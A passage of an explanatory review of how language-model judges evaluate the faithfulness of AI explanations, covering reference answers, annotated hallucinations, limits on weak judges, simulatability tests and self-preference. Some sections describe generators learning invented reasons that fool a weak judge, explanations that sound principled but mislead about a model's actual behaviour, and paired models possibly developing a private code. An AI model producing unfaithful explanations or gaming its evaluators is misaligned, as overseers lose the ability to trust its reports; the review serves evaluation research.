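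A correct reference can matter more than a better judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references could grade the same answers more accurately than GPT-4o without them. Correct references written by a model also helped. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had confirmed, and 0.69 with a human-written reference.

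A wrong reference is worse than no reference. When people edited the references to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style, the average kappa fell to 0.21, mostly because the judges rejected correct answers. Sometimes a judge identified the error in the reference and overruled it, but more often it approved an answer because it misjudged the answer as matching the reference.

The researchers found that 15 of the 40 reference answers MT-Bench supplies for maths and reasoning, all written by GPT-4, were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning matters especially when grading explanations, because a judge that compares only the final answers would approve an explanation with a false step if its conclusion was correct.

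A useful reference for an explanation therefore has to cover the reasons as well as the conclusion. This is straightforward when a lender has a written rule, but harder for a maths problem with several valid solutions, because a judge may penalise an explanation that uses a different method from the reference.

### Giving the judge annotated hallucinations

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of reference on summaries. They used FaithBench, a dataset of 75 articles with ten summaries each, in which people marked the hallucinations. Its creators chose articles whose summaries had made automatic detectors disagree, so the items are harder than usual.

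Their method, FaithJudge, gives the judge the article and the other nine summaries, with annotations showing which passages people marked and why. The judge then decides whether the tenth summary contains a hallucination. The table compares each judge's result using this method with its best result without the annotations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on faithful summaries and on hallucinated ones, so guessing gives 50%.

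| Judge | Without annotations | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

In both conditions the judges had the article, which contained everything they needed to check the summary. Their low scores without annotations were therefore due to difficulty in checking rather than missing evidence. The annotations probably helped by pointing to the parts of each article that models tend to get wrong. If several generators make the same mistake, the judge can use the annotations to recognise it in a later summary instead of having to find it unaided.

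Annotations help only if the judge is able to use them. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing from them, although Qwen 2.5 7B, which is slightly smaller, gained 14 points. Even with the annotations, o3-mini-high missed 74 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones.

These results also apply well to explanations of a source document, but people first have to annotate several explanations of the same source, which is a lot of work. The method suits new explanations that repeat mistakes the annotators have already seen, but it may help less when a new generator makes new ones.

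### When the generator is better than the judge

A judge that grades answers by whether they match its own can rank better generators below worse ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes-or-no questions, when every generator correctly answers all the questions that the judge does.

Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly, and two generators answer 85 and 95 correctly. The weaker generator's 15 mistakes are all on questions that the judge also got wrong. Each question has only two possible answers, so their wrong answers are the same, and the generator matches the judge on 80 + 15 = 95 questions. The stronger generator shares only 5 mistakes with the judge and matches it on 80 + 5 = 85, so the judge ranks the weaker generator first.

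Real models don't meet this condition exactly. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama's own accuracy was 79%. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one but did not completely reverse it.

A judge that makes more errors can rank generators better if its errors are random. In another experiment, the researchers simulated a judge that gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, and it ranked the generators almost perfectly. Random errors lower every generator's score in a similar way, but a generator that makes the same errors as the judge gets a higher score for them.

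High agreement with trusted labels doesn't rule out such errors. If a judge agrees with the labels on 85% of each generator's outputs, its estimate of the share that are good could be off by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. When comparing two generators, the errors could go in opposite directions, so only a true difference of more than 30 points would guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly.

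### Why such a judge can at best halve the trusted labels

Evaluators can correct a judge's average by collecting trusted labels on a small random sample. The hope is that a large number of cheap verdicts will then replace most of the expensive labels. Dorner and colleagues show how little this can save when the judge is no more accurate than the generator. Their result assumes that:

- each output is either good or bad (here, faithful or unfaithful), and the judge's verdict is also one of two values;
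- the evaluator has trusted labels for a random sample and judge verdicts for many more outputs from the same source;
- the method gives an unbiased estimate of the share of good outputs and uses only the labels and verdicts, not knowledge of which items are hard;
- the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the generator's outputs are good.

They prove the limit by finding the highest possible correlation between verdicts and labels, but a counting argument leads to the same limit. Suppose 900 of a generator's 1,000 explanations are faithful, and the judge is wrong about 100 of the 1,000. If the judge flags 60 of the 100 unfaithful explanations, it misses 40, so its other 60 errors must be faithful explanations that it wrongly flagged. Half of the 120 explanations it flags are therefore faithful. The same is true if we replace 60 with any other number, and if the judge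 makes more than 100 errors, more than half of the explanations it flags are faithful.

The number of trusted labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance that the judge's verdicts leave unexplained. In a group where a share p of the explanations is unfaithful, the variance is p(1 − p), which is at least p/2 when p is at most one half. Both the flagged and the passed explanations meet this condition, so the remaining variance, averaged over the two groups, is at least half the overall share of unfaithful explanations, or 0.05 in the example. Without the judge, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

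So even with unlimited verdicts, the evaluator needs at least 0.05/0.09 = 56% as many trusted labels as before. In general, if e is the share of unfaithful explanations, the remaining variance is at least e/2 and the original variance is e(1 − e), which is less than e. The evaluator therefore always needs more than half as many trusted labels as before.

The limit can also be expressed through ρ, the correlation between verdicts and trusted labels. The verdicts explain a share ρ² of the variance, so the trusted labels are worth at most

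1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a judge. At ρ = 0.7, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.49) = 1.96, or about a doubling. Under the assumptions above, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The formula gives the best case, which requires far more judge verdicts than trusted labels. If the evaluator adds only one judged output for every trusted label, a correlation of 0.7 gives a gain of 1.32.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. If the trusted labels mark 90% of explanations as faithful, a judge that passes every explanation agrees with 90% of the labels, but its verdicts don't distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

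Dorner and colleagues found that the gain usually stayed below two on MMLU and MT-Bench, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it was grading. The exceptions on MMLU occurred when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the gain, but the gain was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

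The limit doesn't apply when checking is much easier than solving. In a version of the theorem that also covers judges that give probabilities, a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the generator can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of up to 8. Evaluators should therefore compare the judge's error rate with the share of explanations that are unfaithful. A judge that is right 95% of the time may save many labels when 40% of a generator's explanations are unfaithful, but when only 3% are, it can save fewer than half at best.

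### Selecting explanations by a weak judge's score

Developers also use judges' scores to choose the best of several explanations or to train a generator. This makes the judge's errors more harmful, because the highest-scoring explanations are most likely to have scores that overstate their faithfulness.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose explanations vary in faithfulness F and polish P, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores each explanation as wF + P, where the weight on faithfulness, w, is 0.2 for a weak judge and 2 for a strong one. A developer generates several explanations and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how many standard deviations above average that explanation's score and faithfulness are.

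| Explanations to choose from | Score | Faithfulness, weak judge | Faithfulness, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.49 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.64 | 2.90 |

The scores rise equally fast for both judges, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell them apart. As the developer generates more explanations, the gap between score and faithfulness grows from 1.24 to 2.61 standard deviations with the weak judge, but only from 0.16 to 0.34 with the strong judge.

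In the table, faithfulness still improves slowly with the weak judge, but it can get worse if faithful explanations tend to be less polished, perhaps because the true reasons are awkward to explain. If the correlation between F and P is −0.3, the weak judge's choice from 100 explanations is on average 0.26 standard deviations less faithful than one picked at random, while the strong judge's choice is still 2.19 standard deviations more faithful.

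Training repeats this selection many times and also changes what the generator writes. If the judge can't tell that a reason is invented, including it doesn't lower the generator's score, and raises it if the reason makes the explanation more convincing. In the lease example, a judge that doesn't know about the low-value exemption might reward a long and impressive calculation that shouldn't be there. The generator would then learn to write such calculations more often, so the judge's accuracy on explanations written before training could overstate its accuracy on those written afterwards.

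## Judges that must predict a model's behaviour from an explanation

A judge can use an explanation to predict what the explained model will do on some input. The evaluator then runs the model to check the prediction. Because the score depends on the model's actual behaviour, an explanation doesn't score well just for being convincing. The method can therefore provide evidence about faithfulness that a rating based on the text alone can't.

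Suppose a judge has read one of the two loan explanations and must predict how the lender would treat another applicant with income above the limit but equally modest savings. A judge that read explanation A, which gives income as the only reason, would correctly predict approval. A judge that read B might wrongly predict refusal because of the savings. Neither judge needs to know the lender's rule.

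Researchers call a judge in this role a predictor or simulator. The choice of judge still matters, because two predictors can make different predictions from the same explanation.

### What an explanation adds

Simulatability is the judge's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. If a judge is right 62% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, simulatability is 8 percentage points. Without the subtraction, an explanation would get credit for correct predictions that the judge could have made anyway.

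*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out another way a predictor can succeed without learning anything about the model's reasons. When the predictor has to predict the same answer that the explanation is about, the explanation can give that answer away. For example, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and an explanation that such runners are "likely to be exhausted" reveals that the model chose "exhaustion". Hase and colleagues don't consider this leakage a fault, and estimate that it occurs in about 85% of human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another. But evaluators have to control for it, or the score mostly measures how plainly an explanation restates the answer.

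In their control, the predictor makes three predictions for each item: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, the explanation counts as leaking. They compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two results with equal weight.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the predictor's accuracy from 90% to 98%. The other 20 mislead the predictor and lower its accuracy from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises from 84% to 88.4%, which looks like a modest success. The adjusted score is (8 − 10)/2 = −1, because it gives the two groups equal weight and the explanations that don't leak the answer do harm.

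On a set of commonsense questions, the predictor was right 92.3% of the time with one system's explanations and 90.1% with human-written ones. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 and the system's scored −1.3. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations on a five-point scale didn't correlate with the adjusted score, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

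The control depends on the predictor, which in this study was T5-Base, a small language model. Three of the researchers did the same prediction task on 600 items. They could recover the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. In 104 of the 159 cases where the explanation had corrected T5's prediction, it made no difference to the researchers, often because they could already predict the answer from the question. A weak predictor can thus overlook leaks and credit explanations for information that a better predictor wouldn't have needed.

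### Counterfactual questions

Another way to deal with leaks is to ask about a different input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader should expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about how the model reasons. The follow-up is called a counterfactual question because it tests what the model would do with a different input.

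An explanation can be factually accurate and still fail this test. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

Chen, Zhong and colleagues had language models write up to ten such questions for each explanation. Readers decided whether the explanation implied an answer, and questions for which it implied none were dropped. Two measures describe the rest:

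- Precision is the share of these questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's real answer.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. It is higher for "humans do not eat meat" than for "Muslims do not eat pork", because the broader statement applies to more varied questions.

Precision needs to be read alongside how broadly an explanation applies, since a very narrow explanation can be precise by applying to almost nothing. Precision was only about 80% on yes-or-no questions and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. It did respond to bad explanations, falling from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected.

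They also checked whether a language model could replace the human readers. On the yes-or-no questions, two people agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.504. GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.486 and GPT-3 at 0.339. On a harder task, where the explained model chose the better of two replies to a post, GPT-3's agreement with people was only 0.058, barely above chance. GPT-4 reached 0.296, slightly above the 0.265 between people, but people agreed so little on this task that matching them is weak evidence that GPT-4 could replace them.

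Precision isn't compared with a baseline in which the reader doesn't see the explanation, so it can't show how much the explanation contributed. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that it is hard to ensure that readers use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world. An explanation can also omit information the reader needs. For example, a model might answer that a hummingbird outweighs a pea and explain that it compared their weights. A follow-up might ask whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader must know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

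### Weak readers and strong readers

Subtracting the baseline makes the score depend on the judge in a new way. A good explanation can score low because the judge is too weak to apply it to a new case, or because the judge already predicts so well without it that there is little room for improvement.

Suppose an explanation raises one reader's accuracy from 50% to 60% and another's from 85% to 88%. The raw gains are 10 and 3 points. But the first reader had 50 points left to gain and the second only 15, so both closed 20% of the gap. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this share as their main measure and call it normalised simulatability gain:

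(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing heart disease or deciding whom a self-driving car should hit. The cases in each pair were real and differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five models served as predictors. They always saw the tested model's answer to the first case, so an explanation that only restated that answer could not help them. The last column of the table is calculated from the two accuracy columns.

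| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The two stronger predictors gained less than half as many points as the others. Normalising narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The comparison is imperfect because the stronger predictors made about 20,000 predictions each and the others about 122,000, so the two groups may not have been tested on equally hard cases.

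The formula can't fully correct for the judge, partly because it assumes perfect prediction is possible. When a model sometimes answers the same question differently, there is a limit to how accurate any predictor can be. If that limit is 90%, the weak reader in the worked example gained 10 of the 40 achievable points, or 25%, and the strong reader gained 3 of 5, or 60%. The formula gives both readers the same score.

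Inconsistent answers could explain part of the drop in the table. If the common limit were about 89%, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Flash would both have closed about half of the achievable gap. However, when Mayne and colleagues ran two of the explained models repeatedly, their estimates implied limits of about 94% and 97%. So inconsistency is probably not the whole explanation, unless the other models were much less consistent. Explanations may not help with the cases that a strong predictor still gets wrong.

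Explanations also made weak predictors less likely to predict a change that did not occur. On pairs where the explained model gave the same answer twice, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17.2% and 11.8%. Some of the larger gain for Qwen3-32B therefore came from reducing this fault in the predictor.

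These shifts matter less for ranking generators. The five predictors' rankings of the 18 models had a coefficient of agreement of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings, and most of the changes were among middle-ranked models with similar scores. An evaluator can compare generators' gains only when they are measured with the same predictor and that predictor doesn't suit some generators better than others.

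### Gains that another model's explanation can produce

A predictor might benefit from any sensible justification of the original answer, even one unrelated to how the model reached it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap, and the replacements closed 31.7%. Across the five families, the replacements achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations.

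The models' own explanations did better than borrowed ones in every family, by a small but statistically significant 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the gain came from information that an outsider could also supply, perhaps because different models weigh age or cholesterol in similar ways. A large simulatability gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model's own reasoning. The margin over a borrowed explanation is better evidence and takes little extra work to measure.

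Even when explanations improve predictions on average, some can mislead the predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it swerved into the men. A judge rating the explanation would see nothing wrong, because it sounds principled. For ten models, Mayne and colleagues report the share of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalised gain of −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without them.

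### GPT-4.1 compared with people

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared a weaker judge (GPT-3.5 Turbo), a stronger one (GPT-4.1) and 28 people. The explained models answered yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions. The researchers made others using what they call pragmatic perturbations, which change one aspect of the original question, for example by replacing "all" with "some", substituting a related word, or adding background facts.

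Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 to 32 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15 to 16. People's accuracy rose by 2 points, from 61.4% to 63.4%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that explanations help weak judges most and people hardly at all.

The scoring rule accounts for much of this. The judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. The table shows the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations on follow-up questions that GPT-4 also wrote.

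| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with | GPT-4.1, without | GPT-4.1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy when guessing | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |

With explanations, the two judges performed almost identically. The gains of 33 and 15 points differ because GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to guess more often without an explanation. When the judges did guess, explanations improved their accuracy by only 4 and 2 points. If each declined question earned half credit, as a coin toss would on average, the gains would shrink to about 16 and 7 points, though the weaker judge would still gain about twice as much.

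The choice of follow-up questions also affected which judge seemed to benefit from explanations. When a follow-up included extra background facts, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answer 82.2% of the time without an explanation and 83.2% with a step-by-step one. The same explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 60.3% to 81.8%. An evaluator who used only such questions with GPT-4.1 would conclude that GPT-4's explanations were nearly useless.

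Neither judge closely matched people's predictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same yes-or-no prediction as people on about 60% of the shared items and GPT-4.1 on about 57%, compared with 50% for two fair coin tosses. So a more capable predictor isn't necessarily a better stand-in for human readers. A strong judge may recover information from an explanation that people would miss, so its predictions may not show what people learn from it.

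Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after they read the explanations, but their accuracy barely changed. Some of the increase may have come from practice, since they always predicted without explanations first. One participant read that a mail carrier's job had been compared with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail turning a correct prediction into a wrong one. Predictors can still make this kind of error in a prediction test, although the test can detect it.

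### Does fluent rewriting help a predictor?

If fluent prose can sway a judge that predicts a model's answers, making an explanation more fluent should raise its score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested something close to this. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. A separate method removed parts of each passage and measured the effect, to find the sentence and word that had influenced the answer most. Hong and Roth put this evidence into a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") or had GPT-4o mini rewrite it as a fluent sentence. GPT-5 mini then had to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage, in 1,204 pairs of questions.

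The template with the full sentence raised exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 points, depending on the model, while the fluent version raised them by only 1.7 to 2.4. DeepSeek-R1 then repeated the test on the explanations for Llama 3 8B.

| Explanation of Llama 3 8B's answer | Gain with GPT-5 mini | Gain with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Template, most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
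| Template, sentence and word | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Model's reasons, written after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Template, most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Both judges ranked the explanations in essentially the same order, and neither rewarded the fluent version. This is encouraging, given the evidence that rating judges favour polished text. But the fluent version may have scored lower because the rewriting left out facts as well as changing the style. In one example, the quoted sentence describes an invention from 1804 and its purpose, while the rewritten version mentions only the inventor and his 1805 patent.

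The size of a gain depended heavily on the judge. The gain from the quoted sentence was more than four times as large for GPT-5 mini as for DeepSeek-R1. With the rewritten explanations, the two judges made exactly the same prediction only 14% of the time, largely because DeepSeek-R1 predicted much more often that the model would find the question unanswerable.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with explanation. Hong and Roth's printed prompts contain the questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. If the judges never saw the passage, a sentence quoted from it could help by containing the answer to the next question. Randomly chosen sentences raised GPT-5 mini's score by about 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential ones. As in the experiment with borrowed explanations, most of the benefit of Llama's step-by-step reasoning wasn't specific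 to Llama. The reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 when the judge predicted the other two models' answers.

### Descriptions of neurons and learned features

Prediction suits descriptions of a model's internal parts particularly well, because an evaluator can measure how strongly a neuron responds to any text. Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Their simulation score takes three steps:

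1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's response to each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A simulator model reads the description and unmarked passages, and predicts the response to each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.

A strong reader has less of an advantage when predicting a neuron's responses than in the experiments on medical or moral decisions. It may know how a typical model would diagnose a patient, but general knowledge doesn't reveal what one particular neuron does. A weak reader can still lower a good description's score by misreading it. Suppose the predictions a description implies correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.8. If the reader's mistakes add random error with as much variance as those predictions,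 the score falls to 0.8/√2, or about 0.57.

A simulator is more likely to misread some descriptions than others, so its errors can change the ranking of descriptions as well as lower their scores. For example, it may reliably recognise the names of animals but not those of enzymes. A description that names animals might then score 0.8, and an equally accurate one that names enzymes 0.57. An evaluator who discarded the second would lose a good description because the simulator lacked the vocabulary.

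*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses simpler tasks that don't require the judge to give a number for every token. The features it studies are patterns of activity across many neurons, which a separate network has learned to isolate. In detection, the judge reads a description of a feature and several passages, then decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some words highlighted, and the judge decides whether those words activated the feature. Fuzzing is a stricter test of whether the description identifies where in a passage the feature activates. For example, if a feature responds only to the word "water", the description "passages about rivers" may do well in detection but gives the judge little help in choosing the right words in fuzzing.

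Even a perfect judge can miss a hallucination in a description if the passages don't test it. Suppose a feature activates on water but not mountains, and its description is "water or mountains". The judge sees 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. If only 2 of the inactive passages mention mountains, the judge wrongly accepts those 2 and has a balanced accuracy of 99%. If 50 of them mention mountains, its accuracy falls to 75%, even though the description is the same. Choosing inactive passages that fit the doubtful part of the description would reveal the mistake, but switching to a better judge wouldn't.

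Scoring each passage with the description of an unrelated feature is also useful because it gives a baseline for guessing. A capable judge might notice that several passages share a topic and guess that these are the active ones without using the description.

### Putting a model's activity into words

Some newer systems describe a model's internal activity on one particular input, rather than what a neuron does in general. Mayne and colleagues mention activation oracles among recent attempts to train models to put internal information into words. An activation oracle takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it. Its answers are easiest to grade when the evaluator has planted the fact in question, for example by training the other model to keep a certain word secret, because the judge then only needs to compare the answer with that fact. An open question,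 such as what the other model is planning, may have no reference answer.

A natural language autoencoder replaces the reference with a prediction test. One model describes the activity in words, and another tries to rebuild it from the description alone. A close reconstruction shows that the description carries information, but not that every statement in it is true. An invented detail doesn't worsen the reconstruction if the rebuilding model ignores it. Two models that train together might also develop a private code, so that a false sentence helps the reconstruction. Removing one statement at a time would show which ones the reconstruction depends on. To test whether those statements mean what they appear to mean, the evaluator could give the description to a reader that didn't train with the writer, and have it make a checkable prediction about the model's behaviour.

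## Judges related to the generator, and panels of judges

A judge can also be related to the generator whose explanations it rates, either by being the same model or by sharing a developer or training data. As a result, two equally capable judges can rank the same generators in opposite orders.

Suppose two generators each write 100 explanations, and 20 of each set contain a hallucination. Judge P misses 8 of the first generator's hallucinations and 2 of the second's, while judge Q misses 2 of the first's and 8 of the second's. If both judges pass every faithful explanation, each grades 190 of the 200 correctly. But P passes 88 explanations from the first generator and 82 from the second, and Q does the reverse. Both rankings are wrong because the generators are equally faithful, and this error can't be detected from the judges' overall accuracy, which is 95% for both.

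A judge may give higher scores to a generator because the judge favours its own text, because the generator's text is better, or because the judge would make the same mistakes.

### Recognising and favouring one's own text

Self-preference means a judge rates its own text above other text of equal quality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied it in news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed a model two summaries and asked which was better. In a separate prompt, they asked which one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time.

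The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, fit the same relationship. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary that was falsely labelled as their own.

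The label test is evidence that telling a judge who wrote a text can change its verdict, but judges rarely see such labels. The researchers also accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Llama 2's results are especially hard to interpret because it reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries swapped positions, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

### Favouring text that really is better

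A judge can also often choose its own text because it writes well. To separate this from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models.

Qwen2.5-72B compared its own maths answers with another model's, in pairs where exactly one answer was correct. When it chose its own answer, it was right 96.57% of the time, but when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 such pairs and its own answer is correct in 960. If it chooses its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, then 960 of those 994 choices (96.6%) are correct, even though it has accepted 85% of its own mistakes.

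Such a judge might compare its own model with much weaker ones fairly accurately, but it would be a poor choice for finding the few hallucinations in that model's explanations.

### Accepting a mistake the judge would also make

A judge can favour a generator because they make the same mistakes, even if it doesn't recognise the generator's text or like its style. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges graded other models by treating the judges' own answers as correct. Dorner and colleagues showed that this method can rank better generators below worse ones. Shared mistakes led the judges to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider or family. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

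In the lease example, a generator that misses the low-value exemption would produce the wrong accounting treatment, and a judge that also misses it would mark that treatment correct. Rewriting the explanation in another style wouldn't fix the grade, and switching to another company's judge would fix it only if the new judge accounted for the exemption.

### Newer tests that control for quality

When a judge votes for its own wrong answer, it may simply be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the replacement, authorship can't be the reason. The table shows some of the results. The middle column is the average probability the judge gave to its own inferior answer,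 and the last column is that figure minus the probability it gave to another model's inferior answer.

| Judge and task | Own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

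The control reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average. This average seems to include judges that favoured the other model's wrong answer, which count as reductions of more than 100%, so it hides the large excess that remains for Qwen2.5-72B. That judge's maths figure is based on only 20 questions, but it also had a clear excess of 10.3 points on coding questions.

When Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 had any excess preference for its own inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so its judgments may contain errors too. The rerun casts doubt on the amount of self-preference in the original study, but it doesn't explain why swapping the labels changed verdicts.

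The control compares one wrong answer with another, so it also removes much of the effect of shared mistakes. A judge with no excess can still approve hallucinations it would have written itself, if it also approves them from other models.

*Who Judges Matters* controls for quality differently, by holding the generator fixed and changing the judge. Its four judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compared answers by smaller models from the same families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers average support of 0.620, where 0.5 means winning half of the comparisons, while the other judges gave them 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, and the others gave them 0.421. Both judges thus supported their own family's answers by 0.076 more than the other judges did. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, made Qwen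 look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

All four families showed this lift, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It remained when the researchers controlled for blind human judgments of quality. But the judges chose different winners in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, so the result comes from unstable judges and may not hold for better ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar fixed-answer comparison to medical answers.

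*Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead takes the score a model gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold judgment" of the answer's quality. According to Roytburg and colleagues, those gold judgments came from a panel of other language models. Any mistake the panel shared with the judge would cancel out, and the judge would look unbiased.

### Four relations between generator and judge

One practical question is how distant a judge should be from the generator. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, distinguish four relations:

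- **Same model:** the generator grades its own text.
- **Same family:** the judge is another model from the generator's family.
- **Independent:** the judge comes from a different family. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues treat judges that had further training on the dataset separately from those that had not.
- **Distilled:** the judge has the generator's size and architecture but learned from the outputs of a stronger model in another family.

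Their judges graded counterfactuals, which are texts edited just enough to change the correct label. For example, a generator might turn a positive film review into a negative one by changing a few words. The judge assigns a label to the edited text, and the label-flip rate is the share of texts whose new label differs from the original:

label-flip rate = (number of texts with a different label) / (number of texts).

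Four Qwen and Llama models wrote counterfactuals for news topics, film reviews and pairs of sentences, and 15 models judged them. Ninety people labelled a sample, and the researchers ranked the judges by how close their label-flip rates came to those from the human labels.

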